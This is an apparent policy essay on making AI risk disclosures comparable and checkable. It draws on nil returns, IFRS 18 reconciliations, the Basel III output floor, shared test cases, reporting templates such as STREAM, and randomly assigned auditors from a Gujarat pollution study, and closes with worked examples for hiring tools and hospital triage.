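In New York, an employer that publishes no bias audit may not be required to, so a missing audit doesn't show whether the employer has broken the rule. Requiring nil returns, which are forms stating that there is nothing to report, removes this ambiguity. The regulator picks an easily defined group, such as every employer with more than 50 staff, and requires each one to file a form every year. Employers with no software that scores, ranks or filters applicants say so on the form, and a named manager signs it. The others attach their reports. Any failure to file is then a breach, and an inspector can check whether an employer that reported having no such software told the truth.

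The question should be about what the software does rather than how much it influenced a decision, because an employer can dispute the amount of influence. It should also cover software used by recruitment agencies. Otherwise, an employer could hand its screening to an agency and truthfully answer that it uses no such tool.

Heavy penalties alone may not produce the missing reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that appeared to need a pollution audit every year. The state could close a factory that failed to file an audit and cut off its water and electricity, yet about 30% filed nothing in a given year. These factories usually claimed that the rule did not cover them. Some may have been right, because coverage depended on a factory's products and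 on the volume and destination of its waste water. The regulator had no definitive list of covered factories, so it could not easily check these claims. Gujarat did not try nil returns, so the study does not show whether they would have helped.

Some employers would file false nil returns, but a regulator can detect this with fairly little work. If 5% of the nil returns are false, checking 60 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If vendors also have to disclose their clients, the regulator can compare those lists with the nil returns and find many of the rest without visiting anyone. The comparison would still miss employers that built their own tools.

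### Two figures and the path between them

Many companies publish their own profit figure, such as "adjusted operating profit", which leaves out costs they consider unusual. The IASB still allows this under IFRS 18, its 2024 standard on presenting accounts. But for financial years beginning in 2027 or later, a company must explain in its accounts how it calculates the figure and why it considers the figure useful. It must also reconcile the figure to the closest one that the standards define. A company with an adjusted profit of $50 million and an operating profit of $38 million might list $9 million of redundancy payments and $3 million of legal costs as the difference. A reader who thinks redundancies are a normal part of the business can then subtract the $9 million from the adjusted profit to get $41 million.

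Birch could do the same for its triage model, starting from the common count of missed patients and ending with the count from its own incident forms:

| Birch's reconciliation | Patients |
|---|---|
| Low-scored patients who entered intensive care anywhere within a day | 15 |
| Less those whom no incident form mentions | −14 |
| Plus patients on a form who never entered intensive care | +1 |
| Patients on incident forms | 2 |

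An insurer can now compare Birch's 15 with Alder's 40, after adjusting for the number of patients. Birch keeps its own measure, which includes a patient the common measure leaves out. Birch's managers can also see that their forms miss nearly all of the most serious cases.

Companies have not yet had to apply IFRS 18, so there is no evidence on how well it works. Its reconciliation covers only figures made up of income and expenses, so a company with an awkward adjusted profit could promote its cash flow or customer numbers instead. An AI rule that covered only error rates would have a similar weakness, since a hospital could instead advertise how satisfied its doctors were with the model. A reconciliation also does little for people who read only the headline, so a regulator might require both figures to appear in the same sentence and type size.

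### A floor under the bank's own estimate

A reconciliation does not change the deployer's own figure, however low it is. Where money depends on that figure, a regulator can also set a minimum. Under the output floor in Basel III, the latest international rules for banks, a bank's own models cannot bring its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If the models give 50 and the standard method gives 100, the bank must use 72.5. With a capital requirement of 8%, it must hold 5.8 in capital instead of 4.

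The main objection to a floor is that it weakens the incentive to be safe. Suppose the standard method gives 100 for two banks, and accurate models give 50 for one and 70 for the other. Both must use 72.5, so they look equally risky. The safer bank could also take on riskier loans until its models gave 72.5 without raising its capital requirement. Publishing all three figures would show readers which bank is safer, but it would not restore the incentive.

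A floor is also only as reliable as the standard figure used to calculate it. With a floor at 72.5% of the common measure, Birch could report no fewer than about 2.2 missed patients per 1,000, which correctly puts its figure above Alder's 2. But if the common measure were admissions to a hospital's own intensive care unit, Birch's floor would be zero. Banks can exploit similar flaws by choosing loans for which the standard method understates the risk. And because the floor applies to a bank's total, a bank can understate the risk of one portfolio and offset it with a cautious estimate for another.

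The EU has applied Basel III since January 2025 and is phasing in the output floor, with temporary relief for mortgages and for loans to companies without a credit rating. *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025) reported that the full rules would raise banks' risk charges by 8% on average by 2033. The full rules may never take full effect. In July 2026 the European Commission promised "clear proposals" on the floor and the temporary relief. Arthur Cox's *Commission communication on the competitiveness of the banking sector* describes the aim as a calibration that suits EU market conditions. The reform is planned by early 2027, according to Euronews' *EU plans banking reform by early 2027 to unlock billions in investment* (2026). *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) compared options for changing the rules, and making the temporary relief permanent would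 cut requirements the most by 2033.

The French banking supervisor wants permanent changes to the EU's output floor, but its Finnish and Dutch counterparts are resisting (Wilkes, 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*). A French official argues that repairs to banks' models have already dealt with unjustified differences in their figures (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*). This argument deserves some weight because European supervisors have inspected and corrected many models. However, repairs last only as long as supervisors keep inspecting, while a floor keeps working even if inspections lapse.

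Britain plans to introduce its version, Basel 3.1, in January 2027. Mok (2026), in *UK banks face divergent Basel 3.1 capital outcomes*, expects it to raise risk-weighted assets at Barclays but benefit Lloyds.

In March 2026, American regulators instead proposed a single calculation, using standard methods, for banks with at least $700 billion in assets. It would eliminate the current approaches based on banks' internal models (Orrick InfoBytes, 2026). Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, point out that the proposal sets no deadline. Wilkes (2026), in *Europe's next chore*, treats the American position as a rejection of the floor that leaves the EU with difficult decisions. But American banks would escape the floor largely by losing the discretion it limits, so their example is a weak argument for letting European banks keep their internal models without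 a floor.

### The same cases for every deployer

Bank supervisors have compared banks' risk models by giving several banks the same imaginary loans. A regulator could use this method to find out how strictly each deployer classifies AI systems. Suppose it describes 20 hospital systems, from a car-park camera to a triage model, and asks two deployers, Alder and Birch, which are high-risk. Alder picks 12 and Birch picks 5. If Alder later reports 9 high-risk systems of its own and Birch reports 3, readers will know that Alder's stricter judgement probably explains much of the gap.

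The regulator has to fix the conditions of a test as well as its contents. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from a test of how well AI models troubleshoot virology laboratory procedures. OpenAI asked its o3 model and its older o1 model to choose one correct answer from a list, and reported that both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later asked both models to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

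The two versions of the test also had slightly different questions. Even so, the easier format probably hid o3's progress, because both models may have scored about as high as that format allowed. If one developer had reported o1's 59% and another o3's 44%, a reader would have ranked the models in the wrong order.

Deployers may take more care over test cases than over ordinary ones, and vendors may tune their tools to cases they have seen. A regulator can hide test cases among real ones where this is safe, which is easier with job applications than with emergency patients. It can also replace most of the cases each year and reuse a few secret ones so that results can be compared across years. But shared cases come with complete records, so they would not have revealed that Birch's own files left out the patients it had sent elsewhere.

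### Templates, reasons and a register

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published a template for the NIST framework's profiles. An organisation lists who helps manage the system's risks, what each person must do, and at which stage of the system's life their role matters. If Alder and Birch both used it, a buyer might see that Alder has a pharmacist who checks the model every month but Birch has nobody in that role. The buyer still wouldn't know how many patients either hospital's model misses. CSET consulted officials and researchers about the template, but nobody seems to have tested whether it makes profiles easier to compare.

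*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a far more detailed standard for developers' reports on whether a model has enough knowledge to help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria include the number and type of questions, the exact model version, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the uncertainty in the score and how human experts performed. A three-page template helps developers report these details. If a detail could help an attacker, the developer shows it to an independent third party, who confirms in the report that they have seen it.

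The choice of comparison can change how a result looks. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see progress but not how much it mattered. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three tests and was roughly level with them on the other three.

Reed and colleagues, who had all helped to write STREAM, applied it to that report and to one each from OpenAI and Anthropic. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and seven were met by none. For example, no report stated what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. All three reports came out before STREAM, so these scores are a baseline. Somebody would have to score later reports the same way to find out whether the standard has improved them.

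STREAM assesses how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a developer could satisfy every criterion by describing a weak test perfectly. STREAM would let a reader see that one score came from single answers and another from complete sets of answers, but it would not let them convert one score into the other.

A template can also require a reason for each departure from it. European banking guidelines work this way for national authorities, which must comply or explain. According to *Competitiveness of the banking sector and the single market in banking*, a 2026 paper by European Commission staff, publishing who has not complied puts pressure on authorities to follow the guidelines, and banks then follow them exactly as written. Having to record reasons therefore limits discretion, but it may also discourage sensible departures. Birch, for example, might start locking the computers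 in its resuscitation room after a few wrong passwords to avoid defending its exemption. Other deployers will give empty reasons, such as "not applicable to our risk profile". A regulator could accept only reasons that name a fact somebody can check, such as "this hospital has no intensive care unit".

These limits help only if readers can find the reports. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting 44 reports under New York's hiring law. Some organisations had erased an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers could verify their data. They recommend that employers file every audit with the enforcement agency, in a machine-readable format and with the tool's version number, and that the agency publish them all on one page. Without the version number, readers can't tell whether a better result the next year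 came from a fairer tool or from different applicants.

### Auditors whom the factory did not choose

A report can follow its template exactly and still contain false numbers. In Gujarat, each factory that needed an audit hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year. Auditors charged about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

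In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues changed four things at a randomly chosen half of the 473 factories:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

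The colleges also checked some of the factories that still chose their own auditors. These are the results there for particles in the smoke:

| Readings at factories that chose their auditor | Auditors | Colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just below it (75–100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

Across all pollutants, auditors at these factories falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut that share by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both groups reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The factories under the new rules then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest improved the most.

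The old audits were nearly useless for comparison because they put almost three-quarters of the factories in the same narrow band, including some very clean ones, presumably because making up a passing result cost less than taking a real measurement. Even after the reform, auditors still placed 39% of the smoke readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' checks.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so their study cannot separate the effects of each. They argue that the changes support one another. For example, if factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency helps an auditor win work even when someone rechecks some of its readings. The new rules did not make factories more likely to file an audit, so requiring independent auditors does not remove the need for nil returns.

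Factories could still cheat by running their filters on the day they knew the auditor was coming, or by offering a bribe. In an AI scheme, a regulator that favoured the technology could assign lenient auditors unless it had to choose them at random.

Hiring tools may be easier to check than chimneys. An auditor can run last month's version of a tool on last month's applications and should get nearly the same scores, as long as somebody has kept both, whereas nobody can go back and measure last month's smoke. Other AI risks are harder to check because paying auditors for accuracy requires an agreed right answer, and two honest experts may disagree about, for example, whether a patient summary is dangerously incomplete.

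### One hiring tool, three employers

Suppose a supermarket chain, a bank and a bakery in the same city use the same version of a hiring tool that scores applicants out of 100. Each employer may choose its own cut-off score, decide what its recruiters do next and publish any extra measures it likes.

The city sets the remaining rules. Every employer must file a return, and it must cover any tool that scores applicants, however much weight the employer gives the score. Every return includes the women's impact ratio for interview invitations, which an auditor assigned by the city checks. The vendor also runs 1,000 test applications, half from men and half from equally qualified women, through the tool at each employer's cut-off.

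| | Supermarket | Bank | Bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants a year, half of them women | 20,000 | 2,000 | 80 |
| Cut-off score | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Who gets an interview | Everyone above the cut-off | Those a recruiter picks from above the cut-off | Everyone above the cut-off |
| Men and women invited | 4,000 and 3,600 | 200 and 140 | 10 and 7 |
| Women's impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Women's ratio in the shared test | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

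An inspector who had only the impact ratios would probably visit the bank and the bakery but not the supermarket. The bakery's ratio means very little, because inviting two more women would have raised it to 0.90. The shared test points to the supermarket, because at the supermarket's cut-off the tool passes 50% of the men but only 40% of the equally qualified women. The supermarket's ratio for real applicants looks better, perhaps because the women who applied were stronger candidates than the men.

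The bank's cut-off does less harm, so most of its low ratio must come from its applicants or its recruiter. The bank also publishes its own figure, 0.93, which counts only applicants with a certificate that the job requires. Its reconciliation lists the 200 men and 400 women this figure excluded. The regulator can now ask whether the job really needs the certificate.

A floor would matter if the city rewarded good figures, for example by auditing employers less often when their ratio was above 0.8. The common figure puts the bank 0.30 short of equal treatment. If the bank had to report at least 72.5% of that gap, it could claim a ratio of at most 0.78, whatever its own measure gave. That is below 0.8, so it would have to win the argument about the certificate before it could qualify for fewer audits.

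The regulator can therefore compare what the tool does at each cut-off, and how often men and women reach an interview at the two larger employers. It still can't tell which employer picks the best candidates, or whether the bank's recruiter is fair. If the vendor's client list includes a fourth employer that filed a nil return, the regulator knows to visit that employer next.

### Who pays?

An audit takes about as much work for 80 applicants as for 20,000, so a rule that makes every employer buy its own costs the smallest employers the most per applicant. If an audit costs $15,000, the supermarket with 20,000 applicants pays 75 cents per applicant, and the bakery with 80 pays $187.50. It would make sense for the bakery to stop using the tool, even if the tool treated women more fairly than the bakery's owner does.

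Sharing the work changes this. Suppose the vendor has 550 clients, who together receive a million applications a year. The city's auditors check the 50 largest clients every year and a random 5% of the other 500, which makes 75 audits and costs $1,125,000. The shared test costs another $75,000. A levy of $1.20 per application would cover both:

| Yearly cost | Supermarket | Bank | Bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
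| Each employer buys its own audit | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Levy of $1.20 per application | $24,000 | $2,400 | $96 |

These prices are guesses, but the pattern would hold for any audit with a large fixed cost. The bakery would also spend an hour or two on its return. It could copy most of the technical details from the vendor, and it would learn more about the tool from the shared test than it could from an audit of its own 17 invitations.

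Large employers would pay more than they do now, which would give them some reason to object or to build their own tools to avoid the levy. The Gujarat experiment doesn't show how they would react, because Duflo and colleagues paid the auditors with money raised for the study. Small employers would face less scrutiny, since each could expect an audit only once in 20 years. That is probably acceptable for the bakery, whose mistakes affect 80 applicants a year, provided the vendor's test is sound.

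A small hospital like Birch is a harder case. It can't use another hospital's count of missed patients, and a nurse could need several days a year to get Birch's own count from the bigger hospital's records. A health ministry that already holds admission records for every hospital could match patients to admissions itself, so Birch would have to do little more than send a list of its low-scored patients.
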